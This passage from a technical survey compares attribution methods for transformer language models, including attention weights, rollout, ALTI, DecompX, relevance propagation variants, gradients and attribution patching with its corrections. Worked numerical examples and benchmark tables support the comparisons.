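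The LSTM caused part of the problem. When Jain and Wallace replaced it with an encoder that processes each word alone, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification tasks. An LSTM's hidden state at "waste" also holds information about the neighbouring words, so a weight on that state isn't a weight on the word. Transformers also mix information from different words, so the same is true of their attention weights in every layer after the first.

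In the second test, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights at random, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction nearly the same. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 both times. Shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

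Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the second test. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights by hand, separately for each text, so no trained model had produced the alternatives. A binary classifier also reduces a review of about 179 words to one number, and many weightings will give the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention can provide one explanation even if others exist.

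They proposed four tests of their own:

- They fixed the attention weights to be uniform and retrained. On news topics, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) barely moved, from 0.964 to 0.960, while on diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the two news datasets.
- They retrained the model from eight random seeds to see how much attention varies by chance. It was stable on film-review sentences. On diabetes it varied so much for one class that the alternatives Jain and Wallace had found looked less remarkable.
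- They gave the LSTM's weights to a simpler network that sees each word alone. On diabetes, this network scored 0.753 with the LSTM's weights, 0.699 when it learned its own and 0.404 with uniform ones.
- They trained whole models to keep the original predictions while moving attention away from the original weights. This worked, though attention moved less far than under hand alteration. The new weights were poor guides for the simpler network on three of four datasets (0.503 on diabetes), but on anaemia they did as well as the originals.

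*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the last of these on question answering and on inference between sentences, and could not produce different attention weights on either task. The freedom to rearrange the weights may therefore be mostly limited to simple classification.

Jain and Wallace are right that attention weights in these models correlate only weakly with the effect of removing a word. Their broader conclusion, that standard attention gives no meaningful explanation, is too strong, because the weights do hold information about which words matter for the label. But the simpler network shows only that the weights are useful to a different model, which is weak evidence that they are faithful to the original one. The objection to hand-altered weights would also apply to activation patching, which sets internal values by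 hand too. Anyone who accepts patching as a standard should accept that the prediction for the shuffled review hardly depended on which words received attention.

Raw attention does better in current language models than this history suggests, at least on some tasks. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution methods on Llama 3.1 8B by zeroing the highest-scoring tokens, and then by keeping only those tokens. The total score is the model's confidence with only those tokens kept minus its confidence with them zeroed, summarised over different numbers of tokens. On questions about a passage, the plain average of attention weights scored 72.4 and integrated gradients scored 61.6. On film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, they scored 11.5 and 11.1. Attention probably suits questions about a passage because the model has to find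 the answer in one place.

### Attention rollout

A weight in layer 20 points to a position in the stream after layer 19, which by then holds a mixture from many words. Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout in 2020 to trace the mixture back to the input. It averages the heads in each layer and multiplies the resulting matrices:

Ã(l) = A(l) · Ã(l−1)

starting from the identity matrix. If position 3 puts a weight of 0.8 on position 2 in the second layer, and position 2 put 0.5 on position 1 in the first, that path adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the score of word 1.

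*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula in this form and criticises it for ignoring value vectors, MLPs and residual connections. The last criticism is slightly unfair to the original, which replaces each A with ½A + ½I so that half of every position's score stays at that position. But the original uses the same ½ in every layer, regardless of how much the attention layer adds to the residual stream.

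Rollout also has no term for the output, so it gives the same map for "Rome" as for "Paris", and it can't show that a word counted against the answer. It does poorly in tests. You and colleagues found that its scores had correlations of 0.08 and 0.04 with leave-one-out scores on two sentiment datasets with BERT, an early transformer. When Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, removed tokens from Llama 2's input in order of their scores, rollout did worse than random scores on next-word prediction. In the comparison by Jantsch and colleagues, rollout scored below the plain average of attention weights on all three datasets, so combining the layers this way made the explanation worse.

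### Decomposing the vectors

The obvious repair is to score the vector that attention moves. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed this in 2020, with the score

‖α_ij f(x_j)‖

where f(x_j) is the value vector after the head's output matrix. To combine heads, they add the vectors before taking the length. In BERT, they found that many heads put heavy weight on separator tokens whose vectors were very short, so the tokens that dominated the heat maps contributed little. A 2021 version added the residual connection and the normalisation, with the normalisation's divisor fixed at its actual value. Neither version covers the MLPs. Length also ignores direction: two tokens that write opposite vectors of length 5 both score 5, although they cancel.

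ALTI (aggregation of layer-wise token-to-token interactions), which Ferrando and colleagues introduced in 2022, deals with direction. It writes the output of an attention block at position i as a sum y_i = Σ_j T_ij, leaving aside constants, where T_ij is everything position j contributes through all the heads and, for j = i, the residual connection. The score is

c_ij ∝ max(0, ‖y_i‖ − ‖y_i − T_ij‖)

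where the length is the sum of absolute entries and the scores at each position are scaled to sum to one. Suppose y = (4, 2) is the sum of (5, 0) from one token and (−1, 2) from another. Taking away the first leaves a vector of length 3, and taking away the second leaves one of length 5. Since y has length 6, the raw scores are 3 and 1, or 0.75 and 0.25 after scaling. ALTI then multiplies the layers' matrices together as rollout does. It treats the normalisation's divisor as a constant, omits the MLPs, and cuts negative scores to zero, which hides tokens that oppose the result.

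The information flow routes method uses the same measure of closeness, and it did only modestly better than chance on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. This suggests that a vector can resemble the sum it belongs to even when the answer doesn't depend on it.

DecompX (Modarressi et al., 2023) carries whole vectors through the network instead of reducing each layer to a matrix of scores. At every layer, it writes the state at each position as a sum of parts, one for each input token. It holds attention weights and normalisation divisors fixed at their actual values, so each part passes through those steps separately. An MLP's nonlinear function g is harder to split among the parts because it acts on their sum z, so DecompX replaces it with a line through the origin with slope g(z)/z. For example, if the parts are 3 and −1, then z = 2, the common GELU function gives 1.95, and the parts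 become 2.93 and −0.98. DecompX also splits the constant terms among the tokens. Each token ends up with a signed score for each class, and the scores for a class add up to its actual logit.

Scores that add up correctly can still be unfaithful. Suppose a neuron outputs zero for any negative input, and it receives 3 from one token and −3.1 from another. Its total input is −0.1, so its output and slope are both zero, and both tokens score zero. Yet removing the second token would raise the output to 3. Holding the attention weights fixed also misses the influence of words that matter mainly by directing attention elsewhere. In "What is the capital of France?", "capital" may contribute little content of its own but still determine what later heads retrieve.

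### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, works in the opposite direction. It starts with the output score and passes it backward, and at each layer it divides the score among the inputs. The conservation rule says that the total stays the same:

Σ_i R_i(l−1) = Σ_j R_j(l) = f(x)

where R_i(l) is the relevance of unit i in layer l and f(x) is the output score. In a linear layer, input i adds z_ij = x_i W_ij to unit j, and receives relevance in proportion:

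R_i = Σ_j R_j · z_ij / Σ_k z_kj

A small constant ε in the denominator prevents division by zero. If a unit has relevance 12 and its inputs contribute 4, 3 and −1, the inputs receive relevance scores of 8, 6 and −2. A nonlinear function of a single number passes its relevance back unchanged. In a fully linear model, the resulting scores equal the effects of setting each input to zero.

Transformers also contain operations that these rules don't cover. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions applied LRP's rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the MLPs. AttnLRP, by Achtibat and colleagues, supplies rules for normalisation, multiplication and softmax.

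Doubling a vector before normalisation leaves the result almost unchanged, so a gradient-based rule would assign almost no relevance to the input and nearly all of it to a leftover constant. In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed treating the divisor as fixed. AttnLRP does the same, which gives the rule R_in = R_out. Achtibat and colleagues show that this rule also follows from a Taylor expansion around zero.

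The second operation is the product of attention weights A and values V that forms the head's output O. AttnLRP gives half of each term's relevance to each factor. The weight from position j to position i receives

R(A_ji) = Σ_p A_ji V_ip R(O_jp) / (2 O_jp)

and the value V_ip receives the same terms summed over j instead of p.

For the softmax that turns raw attention scores z_i into weights a_i, the rule is

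R(z_i) = z_i · (R(a_i) − a_i Σ_k R(a_k))

Suppose two positions have raw scores of 2 and 0, which give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight carries relevance 1 and the second carries none, the first raw score receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second receives 0. The other 0.76 goes to a constant that belongs to no token, so conservation holds only if the constant counts as an input. *Revisiting LRP* describes another way relevance is lost, which is that earlier rules assign none to the positional encoding, which represents word order.

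### Two tests that rank the rules differently

The main alternative to AttnLRP is Ali and colleagues' CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants and assigns all the relevance to the values. Achtibat and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama 2. They removed tokens starting with the most relevant, and separately starting with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output.

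| Method | Film reviews | Next word on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Gradient×input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 |

You et al. got a different ranking when they compared the scores with leave-one-out on BERT. On film-review sentences, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On full reviews, the two were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Switching off AttnLRP's softmax rule helped most in the middle and later layers, so they suspect that rule is the problem.

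The models differ, and so do the tests. Leave-one-out removes a single word, while the removal curves come from removing many. On full reviews, You et al. also ranked the words by leave-one-out and scored that ranking on the removal curves. It got 3.14, far below AttnLRP's 6.36 and CP-LRP's 6.75. Effects measured one at a time can be a poor guide to the effect of removing many parts at once, and exact patching had a similar problem on the circuit benchmark.

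You et al. also give a simple case where relevance scores can't match the effect of removing inputs. Let y = x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so that y = 24. In a network that computes (x₁x₂)x₃, x₃ gets 12 and the pair gets 12, which is then split into 6 each for x₁ and x₂. In a network that computes x₁(x₂x₃), x₁ gets 12 and the others get 6 each. The two networks compute the same function but get different scores.

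Setting any of the three inputs to zero reduces the output from 24 to 0, so the three removal effects add up to 72. A method that divides 24 among the inputs can't reproduce these effects. Conservation only requires the scores to add up to the output, which makes them easy to compare with it but isn't evidence that they are faithful.

The dependence on grouping also appeared in trained networks. You et al. built two attention networks without softmax that shared the same weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. Across images of handwritten digits, the two networks' AttnLRP scores correlated at 0.79 instead of 1, and neither set correlated much with leave-one-out scores (0.07 and −0.07). Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both networks, but those scores correlated with leave-one-out at −0.37, so passing this consistency test isn't enough to establish faithfulness.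 The test can't be applied directly to a standard transformer, which has a softmax between the two products.

### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, use relevance propagation to approximate activation patching. Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the form of attribution patching but replaces the gradient:

attribution patching: (a_patch − a_original) · ∂L/∂a

RelP: (a_patch − a_original) · ρ

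Here a is a component's activation, L is the measured output (such as a logit difference), and ρ is the propagation coefficient, which multiplies an activation to give its relevance (R = a · ρ). In code, this is an ordinary backward pass that treats the normalisation's divisor and the slope g(z)/z of each activation function as constants.

Many current MLPs also multiply two functions of the same input, one of them a gate. For a product such as 3 × 4 = 12, gradient×input assigns 12 to each factor, or 24 in total. Arora and colleagues prove that an uncorrected attribution doubles each time its path crosses such an MLP, and that halving the gradient there restores the total.

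Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with exact patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. The table covers five of their eight models, and each cell gives the correlation with exact patching, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
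| GPT-2 large | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across all eight models, with the one exception being attention outputs in GPT-2 small. RelP agrees least with patching in the largest model, which is worrying because it is meant to replace patching where patching takes a lot of compute. With only one model of that size and one task, it's hard to say whether size is the reason.

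RelP's average only tied with that of plain edge attribution patching on Llama 3.1 in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, and the results by task were also close. RelP and edge attribution patching had CMDs (lower is better) of 0.01 each on indirect objects, 0.00 and 0.01 on arithmetic, 0.11 and 0.09 on multiple choice, 0.15 and 0.11 on easy science questions, and 0.15 and 0.18 on hard ones. Arora and colleagues reported the best of several RelP variants, which may make RelP look slightly better than it is.

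RelP's advantage was clearer on individual neurons. On subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 of Llama's MLP neurons to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly. RelP outperformed integrated gradients in almost all of their settings, using one backward pass instead of ten.

They also tested the neurons it selected by intervening on them. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they sorted 23 high-scoring neurons into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and scaled each group's activations up or down. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, each time in the way the group's label suggested. In most of their 50 questions of this kind, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could make the model name the state instead of its capital.

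Arora and colleagues treat attention weights as constants, so their version can't credit a neuron for changing where a later head attends. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the same rule but did not use it in their experiments. Leaving it out was probably wise for the indirect-object task, where some of the known heads work by changing where later heads attend.

### Layer-wise Target Propagation

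Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), the method of Jantsch and colleagues, extends direct logit attribution to indirect effects. Both start from t, the unembedding direction of the target token, but LTP adjusts t at every layer to account for what the later layers do:

t_mid = t(l+1) + g_MLP(t(l+1))

t(l) = t_mid + g_attention(t_mid)

where each g passes the direction backward through a linearised version of the block. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the adjusted direction at that point. LTP needs one forward pass, one backward pass and no second prompt.

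Unlike DecompX, LTP also follows the queries and keys that set the attention weights, using AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax. It gives the value path a weight of 0.5 and the query and key paths 0.25 each, and it splits the weight equally between the two branches of a gated MLP. These proportions are a compromise, because Jantsch and colleagues found that scores for input tokens were best with 50–70% of the weight on content (the value path and its MLP counterpart), while scores for components were best with only about 20%.

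On input tokens, LTP had the highest total on all three datasets. Its lead was small on passage questions (74.8, against 72.4 for average attention) and large on film reviews (30.2, against 11.9 for the next best method). On components, it scored 123.5 on factual prompts, against 81.4 for attribution patching. On indirect objects, it scored 86.9, below the 92.9 for ranking attention heads by the size of their activations.

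Those tests set components to zero, so Jantsch and colleagues also compared LTP with exact patching on all 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B, using 200 indirect-object prompts. The scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation over all the heads was only 0.39, but about 900 of them had almost no effect, so their order is mostly noise. Among the heads with a real causal effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and the signs always agreed. However, patching was used to identify those heads, and a researcher who runs only LTP doesn't know which they are, so the overlap of 14 in 20 is a better guide to practical use.

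LTP scores a logit rather than a probability, so it misses some suppressive heads. A head that makes "Mary" more likely only by lowering the logit for "John" doesn't change the logit for "Mary", so it scores zero. Jantsch and colleagues give the negative name mover heads as an example. This is odd, because those heads are known for lowering the correct name's own logit, which a logit score should be able to register. Jantsch and colleagues suggest changing the target as one remedy. A natural choice is the difference between the two names' logits, as in patching.

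### Rules that lose the later layers

Some versions of relevance propagation fail for a mathematical reason. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf gave the proof in *When Explanations Lie* (2019). It concerns rules that count only positive contributions, which were popular because they produce clean heat maps. Under such a rule, each backward step multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues show that under mild conditions, the columns of a long product of these matrices all come to point in the same direction, so the product approaches a matrix of rank one:

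Z₁ Z₂ ⋯ Z_n → c γᵀ

If r is the relevance at the output, the relevance at the input becomes c(γᵀr). The vector c sets the pattern of the heat map, while r affects only its overall brightness, and scaling the map for display removes that effect.

To see how quickly this happens, we can compare explanations of two classes when every layer uses the matrix with columns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7). The explanation of class 1 starts from (1, 0), and the explanation of class 2 starts from (0, 1).

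| Layers passed | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.800, 0.200) | (0.300, 0.700) |
| 5 | (0.613, 0.388) | (0.581, 0.419) |
| 10 | (0.600, 0.400) | (0.599, 0.401) |

After ten layers, the maps for the two classes are practically the same. In a real network, the later layers may determine whether the output is "cat" or "dog", but the map would be the same for both.

The proof doesn't cover rules that keep negative contributions, because cancellation can preserve the differences between columns. These rules include the proportional rule for linear layers, AttnLRP for language models, and RelP. For image transformers, Achtibat and colleagues use a variant that gives extra weight to positive contributions. This variant raised CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06, but with enough extra weight it would become the kind of rule that fails. Attention rollout is also a product of non-negative matrices,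 so it risks the same convergence in deep models.

### Cost, and use in a loss

To penalise a model's attributions, a developer needs the derivative of the attribution score with respect to the model's weights. The table shows how much compute each score takes for a text of N tokens, before any training, and what its derivative involves.

| Method | Cost of the scores | Derivative for a loss |
|---|---|---|
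| Attention weights | one forward pass | ordinary backpropagation |
| Rollout | one forward pass and a product of N × N matrices per layer | ordinary backpropagation |
| Value-weighted norms | one forward pass and a vector for each pair of positions | ordinary backpropagation |
| ALTI | as for norms, plus rollout's products | ordinary, but zero wherever a score is cut to zero |
| DecompX | one forward pass that carries N vectors per position | ordinary, but with very high memory use |
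| AttnLRP | one forward and one backward pass | backpropagation through the backward pass |
| RelP | two forward passes and one backward pass | the same, with the constants restored |
| LTP | one forward and one backward pass | the same, with the constants restored |

Attention weights are the easiest attribution to train on, although fast attention code never stores the full attention matrix, so it has to be recomputed. The risk is that training changes the attention but leaves the predictions much the same, as happened when Wiegreffe and Pinter trained adversarial models with a loss on attention weights.

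LTP's running times show how much faster than activation patching the methods at the bottom of the table can be. On short factual prompts, LTP took 5 seconds and patching took 15. On long passages, LTP took 129 seconds and patching took 5,371. DePass, a recent method that carries decomposed states forward much as DecompX does, took about as long as patching on both kinds of text.

Software usually implements the constants in RelP by detaching a quantity, which makes the program ignore how that quantity depends on the weights. This is harmless when the scores are only read, but it gives the wrong derivative when they enter a loss. Take a neuron with the SiLU activation, x · σ(x), where σ is the logistic function. At x = −3 its score is −0.14, and the true slope of the score is −0.09. With σ(x) detached, the program computes a slope of +0.05, so a training step meant to lower the score would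 raise it. A developer can avoid this by writing the propagation rule as an ordinary formula with nothing detached, but this requires more memory and a second backward pass.

Positive-only rules have a worse problem when the map is used in a training loss. If the map hardly depends on the later layers, its derivative with respect to their weights is close to zero, so a penalty on the map would give those layers almost no gradient.

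None of this matters when a frozen scorer supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, because the training algorithm needs only the score's value. Even a detached or clipped score will work.

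## Gradients, gradient×input and attribution patching

Relevance propagation changes the rules of the backward pass, but the ordinary backward pass, which every deep learning library provides, already yields an attribution called the gradient. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. Researchers use gradients to score input words, and attribution patching uses them to estimate the results of activation patching.

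### Gradients on the input

For an output f, such as a logit, and an input with entries x_i, the plain gradient score of x_i is ∂f/∂x_i. One forward and one backward pass compute this score for every entry. The gradient measures how sensitive f is to x_i, which can differ a lot from how much x_i contributes to f. If f = 3x₁ + 0.1x₂, with x₁ = 0.01 and x₂ = 100, the gradients are 3 and 0.1, but the two inputs add 0.03 and 10 to the output.

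Gradient×input multiplies each gradient by the input, or more generally by its distance from a baseline x′ that represents the input's absence:

(x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i

For text, each entry belongs to a token's embedding, and the token's score is the sum of its entries' scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common baselines: zeros, the average of the data, a sample from the training data, or something suited to the input, such as a blurred image. An input that equals its baseline always scores zero, so black pixels can never count as evidence when the baseline is black.

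Gradient×input relies on the slope at a single point. Suppose f(x) = min(x, 1), the baseline is 0 and x = 3. Moving from the baseline to the input raises the output by 1, but the function is flat at x = 3, so the score is 0. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

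In the example, the slope is 1 for the first third of the line and 0 after that. The average slope is 1/3, so the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

Integrated gradients scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. This follows from the chain rule, because multiplying each input's gradient by its distance from the baseline and summing the results gives the rate at which f changes along the line from x′ to x. Software approximates the integral with m points, each needing a forward and a backward pass. Expected gradients uses random points instead of fixed ones, usually with random baselines too, and averages over many samples.

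| Method | Cost per input | Do the scores add up to the change in output? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | one forward and one backward pass | no |
| Gradient×input | one forward and one backward pass | only in special cases, such as a linear f |
| Integrated gradients | m forward and m backward passes | yes, as m grows |
| Expected gradients | one forward and one backward pass per sample | yes, on average over samples |

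Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs, and the same is true of conservation in relevance propagation. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a stronger negative result in 2024. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as showing that any method that is both complete and linear can fail to beat random guessing about how a model would respond to a changed input. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model. The methods also disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

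### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in 2023, is gradient×input applied to an internal activation. If a is a component's activation in the current run, a′ is its activation on the other prompt and M is the measured output, then the true effect of the patch and its estimate are

true effect: Δ = M(a′) − M(a)

estimate: Δ̂ = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

The activation on the other prompt replaces the baseline. One backward pass gives ∂M/∂a for every component. RelP uses the same formula with a different coefficient instead of the gradient.

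The estimate assumes that M is linear between a and a′. Take M(a) = a², patched from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The slope at 1 is 2 and the distance is 2, so the estimate is 4, half the true effect. Patching from 3 to 1 instead overestimates the size of the effect. The slope at 3 is 6, so the estimate is −12, while the true effect is −8.

A second-order correction accounts for the change in slope by adding half the second derivative times the squared distance. This adds ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, the exact amount missing in the first case. Integrated gradients also gives the correct change, because the average slope between 1 and 3 is 4, and 4 × 2 = 8.

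Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, apply this analysis to language models. Writing δ for a′ − a, they split the error into two terms:

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation, so δᵀHδ measures how much the slope changes in the direction of the patch. Φ(δ) is the sum of the remaining higher-order terms. Its size is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where L₃ is an upper bound on how fast H changes between the original and patched activations. For M(a) = a², H is constant, so Φ is zero.

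Computing the first term doesn't require building H, which would be enormous. A program can take the gradient, multiply it by δ, and differentiate the result again. This gives the Hessian-vector product Hδ, and adding ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate gives the corrected score. (Penalising a model's gradients during training needs the same double differentiation.)

The two terms also provide a warning sign that needs no patching. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score:

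R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

This score is the size of the correction relative to the estimate. In the example it is 8 / (2 × 4) = 1, so the missing term is as large as the estimate. In a test on the attention heads and MLP neurons of Pythia-410M, a small open model, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than 50%. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flags were correct. The score is therefore more useful for deciding which estimates to check than which to reject. It did much better without the quarter of components that had the smallest patches or the smallest effects.

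### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how the later network responds to a patch, and little from the patched component's own nonlinearity. For MLP neurons in three model families, they found that the second derivative of the model's output with respect to a neuron's input z was 2 to 66 times larger than the second derivative of the neuron's activation function, f″(z). The correlation between the two was only 0.04. Using f″(z) to correct the estimates produced errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

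For attention heads, the conclusion has to be right. Zhang and Wang patch a head's output, and every nonlinear step after that point belongs to a later part of the network. For neurons, the evidence is weaker. If a = f(z) is the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = (dM/da) · f″(z) + (d²M/da²) · f′(z)²

The first term is the neuron's own nonlinearity, scaled by how strongly the output depends on the neuron. Comparing the left side with f″(z) alone leaves out that scaling, so the two could differ by a factor of 66 even if every later layer were linear.

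Another result in the paper suggests the opposite for neurons. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% for patches made before the activation function and 6.2% for patches made after it. Patching the same neuron at either point has the same true effect and passes through the same later layers, so the activation function must account for most of the difference. A researcher can avoid that part of the error without extra computation by scoring the neuron's output instead of its input.

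### Error rates and a misranked head

The table gives errors for attention heads on three kinds of task. "Indirect objects" is the "Mary and John" task. Greater-than prompts look like "The war lasted from the year 1742 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a later year. Each figure is the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The five-step correction divides the patch into five smaller ones and corrects each.

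| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
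| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

The median error across all heads was much smaller, between 4% and 7% in four small models, and one correction reduced it to between 0.5% and 1.3%. Attribution patching is therefore often least accurate on the heads that matter most to a task.

Zhang and Wang's results for integrated gradients are strange. They integrate along the path of one head at a time, which should give that head's exact effect as the number of steps grows. But on Pythia's indirect objects, the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. On facts in Gemma-2-2B, integrated gradients and the five-step correction agree to within 0.1 points, but both are about 41% off. Since both methods should converge on the true effect, the reference patch may be measuring something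 slightly different from what they estimate. The comparisons between methods are still informative, but gradients may not be the cause of all of the large errors on facts.

Such errors can push an important head down the ranking. In GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11) attends to the previous token, and earlier work had identified it as part of the indirect-object circuit. Its true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 heads would have missed it. One correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold of 0.3.

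### When one correction overshoots

On indirect objects in Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error, from 22.3% to 47.5%. This can happen when the patch is so large that the second derivative at the starting point no longer describes the rest of the path. For example, if M(a) = e^(−a) and the patch moves a from 0 to 3, the true effect is −0.95. The first-order estimate is −3, and the correction adds 4.5. The result is +1.5, which has the wrong sign and is further from the true effect than the first-order estimate.

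Splitting the patch into steps reduces the error. Five steps of 0.6, each with its own gradient and correction, give a total of −0.88 for e^(−a). The bound on the remaining error falls with the inverse square of the number of steps, and in Pythia five steps reduced the error to 18.0%.

Zhang and Wang also tested the corrections on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Five-step scores, computed separately for each connection, beat EAP-IG-inputs on both CPR and CMD in five of the six combinations of model and task they completed. On indirect objects in Qwen 2.5, the CMD was 0.018. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.49 that Mueller and colleagues found for exact patching on the same task, because an accurate estimate of single patches should share their weaknesses. Exact patching takes so much compute that it was run on only a small number of examples, which may explain more of its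 poor score than the interactions between connections do.

How long the correction takes depends on how a researcher computes it. On Pythia-410M, attribution patching took 0.8 seconds per prompt and the corrected version took 2.2. The corrected version is this fast because it computes one Hessian-vector product for all components together, but that product mixes each component's own curvature with its interactions with all the others. Isolating a single component's correction requires a separate product with two backward passes, whereas patching the component exactly takes one forward pass. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that one Hessian-vector product on Qwen3-8B took as long as about 15 exact patches, so exact patching is better for a short list of suspect components.

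### AtP*, EAP-IG and GIM

Three earlier fixes change how the gradient is computed or averaged. The first, AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), addresses two kinds of false negative, where a component with a large effect gets a score near zero.

Saturated attention is one source of error in attribution patching. Suppose a head chooses between two positions with raw scores of 10 and 0, and so puts 99.995% of its attention on the first. If a patch lowers the first score to −10, nearly all of the attention moves to the second position. But the softmax is almost flat at the original scores, so the gradient predicts that the first position's weight will fall by only 0.0009. AtP* recomputes the softmax exactly when it patches queries or keys, and uses the gradient only for the computation after the softmax.

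The other kind comes from cancellation. If a component raises the output by 5 along one path and lowers it by 4.9 along another, the gradient gives 0.1, and a small error in either part can hide a real effect. AtP* applies dropout to the backward pass, so the two parts no longer always cancel. To check for effects the method still misses, Kramár and colleagues set aside the high-scoring components, patch random subsets of the rest, and use the results to put a statistical bound on those effects.

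In Zhang and Wang's reimplementation on Pythia-410M, AtP* lowered the median error on attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%. It barely helped on MLP neuron inputs (35.2% to 33.8%), as expected from a method that mainly corrects errors from attention.

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, scores the connection from component u to component v as

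(a′_u − a_u) · (average of ∂M/∂(input of v) over m steps)

The version of EAP-IG that does best on the benchmark runs the model at each step on a blend of the two prompts' embeddings. All activations therefore change together, and m passes are enough for every connection. This takes far less compute than integrating along one head's path at a time, which Zhang and Wang estimate would take 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1-8B. But unlike that method, EAP-IG measures how much a connection contributes while everything else is changing too, which probably helps on a benchmark that removes thousands of connections at once.

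EAP-IG's results also vary with the data. Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2026) analysed its variance as a statistical estimator, and Zhang and Wang cite them for finding its results unstable when the prompts or its settings change. A circuit found from one sample of prompts may therefore partly reflect that sample.

The third repair is Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), from Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. It targets what they call attention self-repair. If a head gives position j a weight of α_j and a value vector v_j, its output o changes with that position's raw score at the rate

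α_j (v_j − o)

Suppose two positions hold the same value vector and share all the attention. Then o equals v_j, and the rate is zero for both. This is correct for each position alone, because when one loses attention the other gains it and the output stays the same. But the gradient misses the effect of both losing attention together. GIM restores some credit to both positions by computing the softmax gradient at a higher temperature, as if attention were spread more evenly. It also holds the normalisation's divisor fixed and rescales the gradient where the network multiplies two activations.

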